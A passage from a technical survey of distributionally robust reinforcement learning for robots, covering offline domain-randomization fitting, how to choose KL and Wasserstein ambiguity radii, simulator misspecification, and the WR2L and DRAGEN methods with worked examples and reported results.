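Tiboni and colleagues also tested the methods on a real Franka arm, which had to push a box with steel bolts packed into one side. DROPO's policies were consistently better than those based on DROID, BayesSim or uniform ranges, and brought the box as close as 2 cm to its target. DROPO fitted a standard deviation of only 0.13 grams for the mass, so its advantage over DROID probably came from better estimates of the parameter means, not from more randomization. In a second task, hitting a hockey puck, DROPO and DROID performed about equally well and both beat uniform ranges.

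### What happens as the log grows

Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove when fitting by maximum likelihood finds the right parameters. They assume that one value ξ* in the simulator reproduces the real robot exactly and that the logged transitions are independent draws. They also make four technical assumptions:

- The probability density of the next state is bounded and changes continuously with ξ.
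- The search covers a closed and bounded set of means and covariances.
- Every candidate distribution gives each logged transition a density above some fixed positive number.
- Only a distribution with all its probability on ξ* reproduces the real transitions at the states and actions in the log.

Under these conditions, the fitted mean converges in probability to ξ* and the fitted covariance to zero. If the log-likelihood of each transition also changes at a bounded rate as the mean and covariance change, both converge with probability one.

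Some of the conditions can be weaker. For convergence in probability, the transitions may depend on one another if the sequence is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics stay constant and can be estimated from a long log. The third condition rules out ordinary Gaussian noise, but Fickinger and colleagues replace it with a milder limit on how often very unlikely transitions occur. The fourth condition fails if several explanations match the log equally well. The fit then approaches the set of those explanations, but the theorem does not determine which one.

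This result supports using offline fitting to find the centre, but it creates a problem for KL balls. As p₀ narrows towards a point, a KL ball of fixed radius shrinks with it, and in the limit the ball contains only p₀, whatever the radius. For the mass of the Franka arm's box, a radius of 0.11 lets the mean shift by only 0.06 grams. A Wasserstein ball does not have this problem, because its radius is in the parameter's own units.

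### One robot or a population

ξ has an actual distribution when it varies across a population, such as the hundreds of floors on which a company runs its robots, or the thousands of slightly different motors it builds. Measuring 20 floors chosen at random gives 20 samples from that distribution. The main uncertainty is then how far the sample might differ from the population, which can be bounded at a chosen confidence level.

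If there is only one robot, ξ has one value and p₀ describes the engineer's uncertainty about it. More recordings narrow p₀, but they do not add samples of ξ. For example, a thousand drag tests on the same floor measure only one floor. The radius then has to reflect distrust of the prior or of the simulator, and distrust of the simulator should not shrink automatically as recordings accumulate.

Several arguments for a ball still hold in this case. The robust value is a lower bound on the expected return under every belief in the ball, so it protects against a badly chosen prior. The dual variable still gives the rate at which the robust value falls as the radius grows. But the guarantee about a fleet's average no longer applies, and a radius calculated from a sample size is meaningless.

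An engineer who can bound the error in the prior can use that bound to set the CVaR level. Suppose the prior density may be wrong by a factor of up to c, in either direction, at any ξ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the recordings and divides by a normalizing constant. The product and the constant can each be wrong by a factor of c, so the posterior density can be wrong by at most c². CVaR covers all distributions whose density is at most 1/α times that of p₀, so α = 1/c² protects against every such prior. In the friction example, where p₀ gives frictions 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the fast and careful controllers have equal CVaR at α = 0.525, or c = 1.38. By this criterion, the careful controller is the better choice if the engineer thinks the prior could be off by more than about 40%. The criterion is slightly too cautious because CVaR also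 covers distributions that no such prior produces.

A statement about the one actual robot requires a different set, such as a credible region, which contains ξ with a chosen posterior probability and can be used for minimax training. If p₀ is the posterior, friction is 0.7 or 1.0 with probability 90%, so with that probability the fast controller returns at least 80 and the careful one at least 75. A 95% region must also include friction 0.4, which reduces these lower bounds to 20 and 60.

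### A KL radius from a confidence level

For a population, let p₀ give equal weight to n independently measured values of ξ, and fix a policy. Write $\bar J$ for the average of its returns at these values and s for their standard deviation. For a small KL radius r, the robust value is approximately $\bar J-s\sqrt{2r}$. The usual 95% confidence interval for a mean extends 1.96 standard errors, or $1.96\,s/\sqrt n$, on each side. Setting the two reductions equal gives

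$$r=\frac{1.96^2}{2n}=\frac{3.84}{2n}$$

The number 3.84 is the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, prove that for KL and other smooth divergences, the coverage of the interval from the worst to the best average return in the ball approaches exactly 95% as n grows. The interval doesn't require a separate estimate of the variance. Its lower end alone is a 97.5% bound, so if only the lower end matters, the smaller radius 2.71/(2n) is enough for 95% confidence.

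Twenty independent measurements give a radius of 0.096. The two controllers perform equally well at r = 0.11, which corresponds to about 17 measurements. The table assumes that the measured floors have the same mix of frictions as before.

| Floors measured | Radius | Robust value, fast | Robust value, careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.192 | 68.7 | 72.2 |
| 20 | 0.096 | 74.2 | 73.6 |
| 40 | 0.048 | 77.9 | 74.5 |

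If the engineer chooses by this lower limit, the careful controller is the better choice with ten floors, and the fast one is slightly better with twenty.

The interval covers the population's average return for one policy chosen in advance, not the return on the next floor. It can still cover that average when the ball does not contain the population distribution. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, points out that if ξ is continuous, a ball around n measured values cannot contain the true distribution, because every distribution in the ball is confined to those n values.

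Requiring the ball to contain the true distribution makes the radius unnecessarily large. When ξ has k possible values, the radius of such a ball uses the chi-square number for k − 1 degrees of freedom, one for each unknown probability. In an inventory problem with 30 observations and a coverage target of 95%, Lam found that balls of this size covered the true average loss 99.6% of the time for k = 5, and in all 1000 trials for k = 10 and above. With one degree of freedom, coverage was between 94% and 95.5% for every k. For the three frictions, the larger radius with 20 floors is 5.99/40 = 0.15, large enough to change the choice from the fast controller to the careful one.

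Training picks a policy for doing well on the same n values used to compute the interval, so the interval may not cover that policy's population average. Duchi and colleagues show that the interval also covers the best achievable average in the population if the optimum is unique and some regularity conditions hold. The guarantee still holds when the optimal policies are neural networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units, since they have the same return at every ξ, but it fails when two equally good gaits do well on different floors. To cover every policy in a class at once, Lam replaces 3.84 with a larger number that depends on how much the returns of different policies vary together. An engineer can avoid the problem by measuring a second set of floors and using those to compute the interval for the finished policy.

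The radius also has to be larger when the measurements are dependent. For suitable sequences of dependent data, Duchi and colleagues' result implies that the radius has to grow by a factor equal to the ratio of the long-run variance to the ordinary variance. If the correlation between returns is 0.5 for consecutive floors and halves with each further floor of separation, the ratio is 3. Twenty floors then give about as much information as seven independent ones, and the radius rises to 0.29.

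Even with independent floors, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing a surface found on 5% of floors. A KL(q‖p₀) ball around a sample that misses the surface gives that surface zero probability. If the robot does very badly on it, the true average can lie far below the interval. The 95% coverage is a large-sample result, and it is least reliable when the sample is small and rare conditions cause very poor performance.

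### Wasserstein radii and the number of parameters

A Wasserstein ball can contain a continuous population distribution, so it is natural to make it large enough to do so with 95% confidence. The cost rises steeply with the number of parameters. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, report that radii derived in this way shrink only at the rate

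$$\rho\propto n^{-1/d}$$

for d parameters, even when extreme values are very rare. This rate applies for d above 2. It comes from the gaps between samples. Most of the population lies between the measured values, and halving the typical gap in d dimensions takes $2^d$ times as many points. For Hopper's eleven parameters, halving the radius takes $2^{11}=2048$ times the data, so a lab with 20 measured robots would need about 41,000.

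*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives a more convenient radius, $B\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)/n}$ for confidence 1 − α, where B is a constant of the problem. This formula cannot hold for large n when more than two parameters vary continuously, because the distance between a set of n points and a smooth distribution over d parameters cannot shrink faster than $n^{-1/d}$. An engineer with eleven parameters therefore cannot rely on it to cover the population distribution.

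As with KL, a much smaller ball is enough to cover the average return of one policy. With 20 floors, 1.96 standard errors of the fast controller's average are 10.4 points. That controller loses 200 points per unit of order-1 radius when friction can take only the three listed values, so a radius of 0.052 lowers its robust value by 10.4 points to 75.6, compared with 73.9 for the careful controller. This radius shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ however many parameters there are. Unlike the KL radius, it depends on how steeply the policy's return falls, so each policy may need its own.

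Blanchet and colleagues get the same rate by choosing the smallest ball that, with 95% confidence, contains a distribution whose best decision is also best for the true population. Their main example is square-root LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. For a fixed number of variables, the distance the ball allows shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times the data. In their experiments, the resulting penalty performed about as well as one chosen by cross-validation, which repeats the fit for many candidate values.

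The method requires a loss that is convex in the decision, so that a zero gradient identifies an optimum. The return of a neural-network policy lacks this property. Its gradient can also be zero at a poor policy, and the radius of the smallest ball that makes a poor policy look optimal is not useful to an engineer. For simulator parameters, the $n^{-1/2}$ rate is therefore a good reason to distrust very large radii, but Blanchet and colleagues' formula does not give the correct smaller radius.

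### Priors and tolerances

A Bayesian ambiguity set replaces the confidence level with a posterior probability. The engineer starts with a prior over possible population distributions, updates it with the measurements, and draws many distributions from the posterior. The centre can be their average, and the radius can be the distance within which 95% of the draws lie. If only one policy's average return matters, the engineer can use a smaller radius, chosen so that the policy's robust value equals the fifth percentile of its average returns across the draws.

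This approach does not depend on a large sample, and it can include conditions that the sample missed. Suppose two of the 20 floors have friction 0.4, six have 0.7 and twelve have 1.0, but the engineer thinks that 0.2 is also possible. The Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for unknown proportions, works like a set of imaginary earlier observations. With one imaginary floor at each of the four frictions, friction 0.2 gets a probability of 1/24 in the centre. The fast controller returns −60 there, and its average falls from 86 to 77.5 even with a radius of zero. If the engineer instead adds a quarter of an imaginary floor at each friction, the average is 83.6. With so few measurements, the choice of prior matters about as much as the radius.

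A guaranteed engineering tolerance can serve as the radius of an order-infinity Wasserstein ball around the specification, without any sample. With several parameters, one can divide each deviation by its tolerance, take the largest result as the ground metric, and set ρ = 1, so that the worst-case distribution can put probability anywhere in the box of tolerances. If p₀ already spreads its probability over the box, adding a ball of radius 1 counts the same tolerance twice.

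The accuracy of a measuring instrument works in the same way. Suppose a friction gauge is guaranteed to within 0.05. If friction can take any value from 0.2 to 1.0, the order-infinity break-even radius in the example is 0.09. The gauge error is smaller than this, so it alone is no reason to give up the fast controller.

An order-2 ball is less extreme than the box, but it fits tolerances badly when there are many parameters. If all eleven of Hopper's parameters vary uniformly and independently within their tolerances, the root-mean-square distance from the specification, measured in tolerances, is √(11/3), or about 1.9. An order-2 ball around the specification needs that radius to contain this distribution. The same ball contains a distribution in which one parameter is always 1.9 tolerances off and the others match the specification. Restricting the worst case to values inside the tolerances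 removes such distributions.

Radii for different sources of error can be added if the ball is defined by Wasserstein distance. If sampling error accounts for a distance of at most ρ₁ and gauge error for at most ρ₂, then by the triangle inequality the true distribution is within ρ₁ + ρ₂ of the measured one. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so KL radii cannot be combined this way.

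### Errors that no parameter value reproduces

All these methods assume that some ξ, or some distribution of ξ, makes the simulator behave like the real robot. But a real gearbox may have play between its teeth that the simulator leaves out, and no setting of mass or friction reproduces that play exactly.

The other parameters can sometimes make up for the error. Tiboni and colleagues set Hopper's torso mass 1 kg too low and kept it fixed during fitting. DROPO changed the other three masses, and their fitted means restored about half of the missing kilogram. No single set of masses explained all the transitions, so DROPO also gave the three masses standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.8 kg, even though the data came from one robot with fixed masses. Policies trained on this distribution performed almost as well as those trained in the correct simulator. DROID's point estimates led to much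 worse policies, and BayesSim's posterior was so wide that the robot hopped more slowly.

The same experiment shows that a wide p₀ can result from model error as well as from real variation in ξ. Fickinger and colleagues' theorem that the fit collapses to a point assumes that the simulator can match the robot. When it cannot, the fit approaches the distribution that best explains the data, which may stay wide.

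Methods that learn from simulated trajectories can fail more abruptly when reality lies outside the simulator's range. For the real box with the steel bolts, one version of BayesSim estimated a centre of mass more than 20 cm from the middle in each direction, an error that is easy to notice because the point is far outside the box. Tiboni and colleagues suggest that the network failed because it had trained only on simulated runs, which were unlike the real data.

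Enlarging the ball does not reliably cover such errors. Under every distribution in the ball, a policy's value is an average of its simulated returns J(π, ξ), so its robust value can never fall below the lowest of them. Suppose the floor example leaves out thick carpet, on which the careful controller gets stuck and returns 10. Its returns on the three simulated frictions are 60, 75 and 80, so its robust value is at least 60 for any type of ball over these frictions and any radius. If the fast controller has enough momentum to cross the carpet and returns 40, the engineer who enlarged the ball and switched to the careful controller has made the robot worse on carpet. A larger ball helps only if the parameters it varies cause problems similar to those caused by the missing effect.

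Fickinger and colleagues do bound the damage in terms of the mismatch itself. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the real distribution of the next state and the fitted simulator's. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, the mismatch adds at most

$$4H^2\Delta$$

to a policy's shortfall from the best possible return. For H = 1000 this is 4,000,000Δ. The return can never exceed 1000, so the bound is useful only if Δ is below 0.00025. Real contacts will rarely come that close, since total variation treats a foot landing a millimetre away as a completely different outcome if both motions are deterministic.

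A better first step is to replay the logged actions in the simulator at many values of ξ. If the real next states regularly fall outside the range of simulated ones, the engineer should improve the simulator before choosing a radius. Missing effects, such as play in the gears, can be added as new parameters so that a ball can cover them. Muratore and colleagues also describe simulators that apply random forces at every step, and others that use a neural network to learn corrections for the simulator's errors.

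If none of this is possible, the robot can sometimes stop. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study policies that imitate an expert and may halt when the dynamics differ from those in training. The learner has the expert's states and actions from the training environment, but only the expert's states from the new one. It picks a main policy and a small set of others, all consistent with the training data. The robot follows the main policy until one of the others would act differently, then stops. For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that with enough data the robot rarely stops in the training environment, and that in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops, however much the dynamics have changed.

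The guarantee excludes any cost after the stop. That is reasonable for an arm that can hold still, but a Hopper that stops in mid-jump falls over. The method also needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, which the builder of a new robot may not have.

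## Training by changing simulator parameters along a gradient

When there are many parameters, a grid search over a Wasserstein ball is too large. A more practical search starts at the nominal value and follows the gradient in the direction that reduces the return. Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning (WR2L), by Abdullah and colleagues, does this with physical quantities such as friction. DRAGEN, by Ren and Majumdar, does it with a learned code that describes an image or a solid object.

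### A ball measured by the robot's next state

WR2L has a single reference vector ξ₀, and another vector ξ lies in the ball if it changes the robot's motion only a little. To measure the change, put the simulator in state s, apply action a, and compare the distribution of the next state under ξ, written $P_\xi$, with the distribution under ξ₀. The constraint limits the average squared order-2 Wasserstein distance between the two:

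$$C(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[W_2^2\big(P_\xi(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_{\xi_0}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]\le\rho^2$$

In a deterministic simulator, this is just the average squared distance between the two next states.

Abdullah and colleagues began with a separate limit for every state and action, which gives infinitely many constraints when states are continuous, and then relaxed this to a single limit on the average. They collect the states and actions by running uniformly random actions in the reference simulator. The average therefore does not depend on the current policy, and the ball needs to be calculated only once for the whole of training, although Zhu and colleagues describe the average as taken over the states that the current policy visits.

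The random actions soon make a Hopper fall, so the average includes little steady hopping. The ball can therefore allow large changes in a parameter that has little effect during a fall but a large effect at full speed.

At ξ₀ the average distance is zero. That is its minimum, so its slope is zero there too, and the first term left in a Taylor expansion is quadratic:

$$C(\xi)\approx\tfrac12(\xi-\xi_0)^{\top}H_0\,(\xi-\xi_0)$$

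Here $H_0$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of C at ξ₀. The ball becomes an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions that change the motion most. $H_0$ has the same role as the matrix Λ in the Mahalanobis distance, but is based on effects on motion instead of measurement errors.

The search inside this ellipsoid returns one parameter vector, not a distribution over parameters, so WR2L is minimax training with the ellipsoid as the set Ξ. The Wasserstein distance in the method's name compares next states.

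### The parameter step

Fix the policy and let g be the gradient of its return with respect to the simulator parameters. If the return were a straight-line function with slope g, the worst vector would minimize $g^\top(\xi-\xi_0)$ over the ellipsoid. With a multiplier λ on the constraint, the minimum satisfies

$$g+\lambda H_0(\xi-\xi_0)=0$$

so ξ − ξ₀ equals $-H_0^{-1}g/\lambda$. Substituting this into the constraint gives $\lambda=\sqrt{g^\top H_0^{-1}g/(2\rho^2)}$, and therefore

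$$\xi_{\text{new}}=\xi_0-\sqrt{\frac{2\rho^2}{g^{\top}H_0^{-1}g}}\;H_0^{-1}g$$

Take an invented robot that pushes a load across a floor. At the reference, a friction of 0.7 and a load of 10 kg, its policy returns 90. The return rises by 80 per unit of friction and falls by 3 per extra kilogram. Let

$$H_0=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad g=\begin{pmatrix}80\\-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad\rho^2=0.02$$

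Within this ball, friction can change by up to 0.1 if the load stays fixed, or the load can change by up to 2 kg if friction stays fixed, since ½·4·0.1² and ½·0.01·2² both equal 0.02.

1. $H_0^{-1}g$ is (20, −300).
2. $g^\top H_0^{-1}g$ is 80·20 + 3·300 = 2500.
3. The square root is √(0.04/2500) = 0.004.
4. The new vector is (0.7, 10) − 0.004·(20, −300) = (0.62, 11.2).

The predicted return there is 90 − 80·0.08 − 3·1.2 = 80. The multiplier λ is 250, so increasing ρ² from 0.020 to 0.021 would lower the return by about another 0.25.

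The return is not linear in friction and load, so the program measures the slopes again at the new point. Suppose the robot has begun to slip there, and the slopes are now 240 for friction and −3.5 for load. The same formula gives (0.604, 10.56), which uses more of the allowance on friction. The formula starts from ξ₀ each time, so repeated steps never leave the ellipsoid.

### Gradients from simulator runs alone

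An ordinary simulator reports returns but no slopes. Abdullah and colleagues estimate the slope by adding random noise ζ to the parameters, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and running the policy under each perturbed vector:

$$\nabla_\xi J(\xi)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}\big[\zeta\,J(\xi+\zeta)\big]$$

This works because J(ξ + ζ) equals $J(\xi)+\zeta^\top\nabla J(\xi)$ plus smaller terms. When this expansion is multiplied by ζ and averaged over the noise, the linear term becomes σ² times the gradient, because $\zeta\zeta^\top$ averages to σ² times the identity matrix. The constant and quadratic terms average to zero because, once multiplied by ζ, they contain only odd powers of the noise. Estimates like this one, which use only function values, are called "zeroth-order".

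The estimate can be very noisy. Suppose only friction varies, the return is 90, its slope with respect to friction is 80, and σ is 0.05. Even if episodes are deterministic, an estimate from one draw has a standard deviation of about 1800, and an average of 100 draws still has an error of about 180. Nearly all of this noise comes from the constant 90. Subtracting the return at the unperturbed parameters cuts the error of the 100-draw average to about 11 without changing the estimate's expected value. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of baseline in the corresponding formula for policy weights. The formula in WR2L has no baseline, but one is easy to add.

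A similar average gives the Hessian of the constraint:

$$H_0\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta}\big[C(\xi_0+\zeta)\,(\zeta\zeta^{\top}-\sigma^2 I)\big]$$

With one parameter and C = ½hζ², the right-hand side is ½h(3σ⁴ − σ⁴)/σ⁴ = h, as it should be. Evaluating C requires only single simulator steps from stored states, so it takes far less computation than running whole episodes, but the program must be able to set the simulator's state. For HalfCheetah's 21 parameters, the matrix has 231 distinct entries. With too few samples, the estimate can have negative curvature in some direction, which makes the step formula fail.

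### The full WR2L procedure

1. Run random actions in the reference simulator, store the states and actions, and estimate $H_0$ once.
2. Start the search at ξ₀.
3. Estimate the gradient of the current policy's return at the current ξ.
4. Compute the target vector from the formula and move part of the way towards it. A standard rule for step lengths, the Wolfe conditions, sets how far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the gradient is small or a time limit runs out.
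6. Run the policy in the simulator with the ξ just found, and update it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in one update.
7. Return to step 2.

In the experiments, each policy update used 5,000 to 10,000 simulator steps, all at the current worst parameter vector. A policy that improves on slippery floors may get worse on grippy ones. The next search may then end on a grippy floor, and the following update may undo the first. Abdullah and colleagues derive the estimators and the parameter step but do not prove that alternating between parameter searches and policy updates ends at a robust policy.

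The first attempt used neural networks to model the dynamics, with the network's weights as the adversary's variables. The networks fitted the training data, but the worst cases were physically impossible. In a cart-and-pole task, for example, the pole changed its angle with no angular velocity. The problem was worse for robots with more joints. Changing the parameters of a physics simulator avoids this problem because the simulator still computes every motion from its equations.

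### What the experiments compared

All tests used the physics simulator MuJoCo. The baselines were PPO and TRPO, trained at the reference parameters, and two earlier robust methods, RARL and PR-MDP. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) trains a second policy to push the robot off balance with external forces. PR-MDP sometimes replaces the policy's chosen action with a possibly adversarial one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that external forces can change at every step, whereas methods that vary parameters typically keep those parameters fixed within an episode.

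On the cart and pole, Abdullah and colleagues varied the pole length from 0.3 to 3, which included lengths outside the ball. WR2L had the best average returns, but the task is easy, and PPO and TRPO also kept the return of 1000 over a broad range of lengths. WR2L also did best when the torso density of Hopper or of Walker2D, a planar two-legged robot, differed from its reference value of 1750, but it gave up some return near that value. In tests that varied both density and friction, a larger ball widened the range of conditions in which the policies worked, as happened for HalfCheetah when ρ² rose from 0.005 to 0.03.

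The hardest test used 1000 simulated robots with every parameter changed. For Hopper, which has 11 parameters, most of PPO's returns were around 1000 and most of WR2L's were around 3000. For HalfCheetah, which has 21, PPO's returns were spread almost evenly over a wide range, while WR2L's were mostly near 4500. WR2L's policies had trained with only torso density and friction varying. EPOpt's Hopper policy had likewise tolerated changes in a mass that never varied in training. Letting WR2L's search change all the parameters during training improved returns somewhat, but most stayed at about the same level.

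Abdullah and colleagues argue that gradient search suits many parameters better than sampling does, because a gradient depends only on nearby parameter values, while sampling needs more draws to find a bad case as parameters are added. That is plausible, but they did not test it. None of the baselines trained on random simulator parameters, and they left out EPOpt because they could not find its code. The experiments therefore show a large gain over training at one fixed ξ, but plain domain randomization might have achieved much of the same gain. They also left tests on physical robots to future work.

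### Local minima and sudden falls

Gradient descent on the return can stop at a local minimum that is not the worst case. Suppose a policy returns 90 at a friction of 0.7, 80 at 0.6 and 60 at 0.8, and the return still rises slightly with friction at 0.7 before it drops. A search that starts at 0.7 then moves to 0.6 and gives a worst case of 80, while the true worst case is 60. Starting the search from several points in the ball makes this error less likely.

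Contact causes a different problem, because it can make the return jump at a threshold and stay flat elsewhere. Suppose a robot returns 100 when friction is at least 0.5, and slips and returns 0 below that. The slope is zero at every friction except 0.5, including the reference of 0.7. The zeroth-order estimate can still work because it measures the slope of the return averaged over nearby frictions. With σ = 0.1, that slope is 54, which moves the search towards lower friction. With σ = 0.05, it is only 0.3. Even at σ = 0.1, only 2.3% of draws fall below 0.5, so 63% of batches of 20 contain no slip and give no indication that lower friction is dangerous.

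A differentiable simulator computes exact derivatives of its own equations, which can be averaged into a "first-order" estimate of the gradient. This estimate is usually less noisy than the zeroth-order one, but in the friction example every derivative is zero, so the estimate is wrong and its lack of noise makes it look precise. Suh and colleagues prove that the zeroth-order estimate is still correct on average when there are such jumps, but the first-order estimate may not be.

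Many simulators replace the jump with a steep ramp, but Suh and colleagues show that this hardly helps. If the return in the example rises from 0 to 100 over a friction range of 0.001, the slope on the ramp is 100,000, and about one draw in 1850 lands there. The average slope over all draws is again 54, but most batches of 100 draws average zero, and a batch with one draw on the ramp averages 1000. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) reports a related difficulty, that the variance of first-order gradients grows exponentially after a contact, and addresses it by cutting the simulated trajectory short at that point.

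A program can also average the two estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its measured variance. With variances of 9 for the zeroth-order estimate and 1 for the first-order one, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the average has a variance of 0.9 if the errors are independent. This rule fails at a jump, because the first-order estimate has a measured variance of zero and gets all the weight. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, add a check that drops the first-order estimate if the returns in a batch vary much more than would be expected from the derivatives.

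On standard robot control tasks, however, Onoda and colleagues got strong results from variance weighting at each time step without any such check, so noise seems to have been the main obstacle there. But like Suh and colleagues, they differentiate with respect to the policy's parameters, not ξ. Although the same formulas apply to ξ, a search for bad parameters moves directly toward the values at which a robot starts to slip or fall, so jumps may matter more in the inner problem.

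*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) instead gets the gradient from a learned neural network, the critic. The program draws a random parameter vector for each episode and stores it with every transition. The critic learns to predict the return from the state, the action and the parameters. Training then changes the policy to raise the predicted return and changes the worst-case parameter vector to lower it. The search for the worst case needs no extra episodes, because it only requires differentiating the critic, which takes little compute, but its result is only as accurate as the critic.

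### DRAGEN: environments without a list of parameters

Ren and Majumdar use a learned predictor for a harder problem, in which a robot hand must handle objects of many shapes and no short list of numbers describes both a mug and a banana well. Their data is a set of example environments, either images or 3D objects, and p₀ gives each equal weight.

An autoencoder supplies the missing parameters. It is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an environment into a short vector z, its latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the environment from z. The codes have 16 numbers for images and 128 for objects. A third network predicts the current policy's cost from z, and all three train together. Their combined loss penalizes poor reconstruction and wrong cost predictions, and has two further terms:

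- A Lipschitz term holds the predictor's steepest possible slope near a fixed value, so that environments with very different predicted costs must have codes that lie far apart.
- A norm term keeps the codes small. Without it, the networks could satisfy the Lipschitz term by stretching the whole latent space.

The ambiguity set is an order-1 Wasserstein ball in the latent space. Training uses the penalty form from Sinha and colleagues, which moves each latent code to increase the predicted cost minus λ times the distance moved. The procedure has five steps.

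1. Train the policy on the original environments.
2. Measure its cost in every environment in the data set, and train the autoencoder and the cost predictor.
3. Pick some environments at random, 64 images or 128 objects, and move each code by gradient ascent.
4. Decode the new codes into new environments and add them to the data set.
5. Retrain the policy on the enlarged set, and return to step 2. The experiments repeated this 30 times.

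DRAGEN moves each environment separately, so unlike WR2L it produces a new distribution, but it does not enforce a radius. Ren and Majumdar found the number of ascent steps hard to tune, so they stop moving each code once its predicted cost has risen by a chosen amount, which was 20% of the range of predicted costs in the pendulum tests. An environment where cost rises slowly may therefore move much further than one where it rises fast. DRAGEN also adds the new environments to the centre of the ball, so later rounds can move them again, and after many rounds a code may be far from any original. The policy then trains on the whole collection, including the easy originals. DRAGEN is a sensible way to generate hard examples, but its final performance is not a robust value at any known radius.

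### Results on a pendulum and a robot arm

In the simulated test, a policy had to swing up and balance a pendulum using images from a camera mounted on the pendulum and pointed at a backdrop. A normalized reward of 0 means the pendulum hung still, and 1 matches the performance of a policy given the pendulum's true state. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

One set of backdrops showed a coloured ellipse. The training images had it at normal size and position, and the test images moved or resized it.

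| Test images | DRAGEN | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.858 | 0.892 |
| Ellipse nearer the centre | 0.432 | 0.359 |
| Ellipse farther out | 0.577 | 0.517 |
| Smaller ellipse | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Larger ellipse | 0.740 | 0.681 |

The alternatives were training without extra images and training with two kinds of random noise added to the images. DRAGEN performs slightly worse than these under the training conditions and better under all others, which is the usual tradeoff for robustness.

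In the other set, the backdrop was a handwritten digit, and the test digits came from a different collection in a more cursive style. DRAGEN had the highest average for six of the seven digits. For the digit 3, Perlin noise, a smooth cloud-like pattern, scored 0.797 against DRAGEN's 0.787, a difference well within the spread between runs. On a black background, this noise may resemble variation in the white strokes. When Ren and Majumdar coloured the backgrounds, DRAGEN had the highest average for that digit too, 0.715 to 0.627.

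They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The averages over all seven digits are as follows.

| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full DRAGEN | 0.727 |
| Perlin noise | 0.683 |
| Random changes to the codes, no cost predictor | 0.681 |
| No norm term | 0.670 |
| No extra images | 0.666 |
| No Lipschitz term | 0.662 |

Without the Lipschitz term, searching for hard images works no better than adding no images. Distances in the latent space then have little to do with the task, and the generated digits look irregular. This is strong evidence that, for a Wasserstein method, the ground metric matters as much as the search.

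The size of the target increase matters too. For the digit 6, a target of 5 or 10% gave about 0.78, 20% gave 0.842, 40% gave 0.654 and 50% gave 0.514. Non-robust training, which used no extra images, gave 0.733, better than the 40% and 50% targets.

For grasping, the policy chose a grip from an overhead depth image, with the friction coefficient fixed at 0.3 during training. A cost of 0 for success or 1 for failure gave the gradient search too little information. Ren and Majumdar therefore based the cost on the lowest friction coefficient at which the grasp still worked, in steps of 0.05, giving eleven levels of difficulty. A similarly graded cost could help with any simulated task that ends in either success or a fall.

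They then tested three policies per method on a real Franka arm with 40 household objects.

| Training objects | Success rate in each run |
|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 0.975, 0.975, 0.95 |
| Objects from EGAD, a data set of varied grasping shapes | 0.925, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Domain randomization | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Originals only | 0.85, 0.85, 0.825 |

Here domain randomization means joining random basic shapes into new objects. DRAGEN picked up two or three more of the 40 objects in each run than domain randomization did. The advantage is consistent, but every run used the same 40 objects, so it depends on only a few of them. DRAGEN also trained in about six hours rather than eight, because building and checking random objects took longer than decoding new ones. The comparison favours realistic variation over arbitrary variation, and it is the only hardware evidence for either algorithm. However,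 it tested variation in shape, so it provides little evidence about a gradient search over mass or friction.

### Ambiguity sets defined by a generative model

Wen and Yang define the ambiguity set with a generative model, such as a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data in many small steps. The model has weights θ and produces samples from a distribution $P_\theta$. Its reconstruction loss measures how badly it reproduces the nominal data. The ambiguity set contains every $P_\theta$ for which this loss is below a budget.

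They prove that the reverse divergence KL(p₀‖$P_\theta$) is at most the reconstruction loss plus terms that do not depend on θ. The set therefore lies inside a reverse KL ball. Its distributions can include values that p₀ leaves out, and nobody has to list the possible values in advance. Unlike the full ball, the set contains only distributions that the model can produce, so new values will tend to resemble the data. But one of the extra terms depends on the entropy of p₀, which is usually unknown, so the ball's radius usually cannot be calculated from the budget.

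To find the worst distribution, the program maximizes the expected loss minus a multiplier times the reconstruction loss. It raises the multiplier when the model exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. The program updates θ by a form of reinforcement learning. It draws samples from the model, measures the loss at each, and changes the weights to make high-loss samples more likely. This doesn't require the derivative of the loss with respect to the sample, so contacts in the simulator would not be an obstacle. For simulator parameters, each sample would be a vector ξ, and its loss would be the negative return of an episode.

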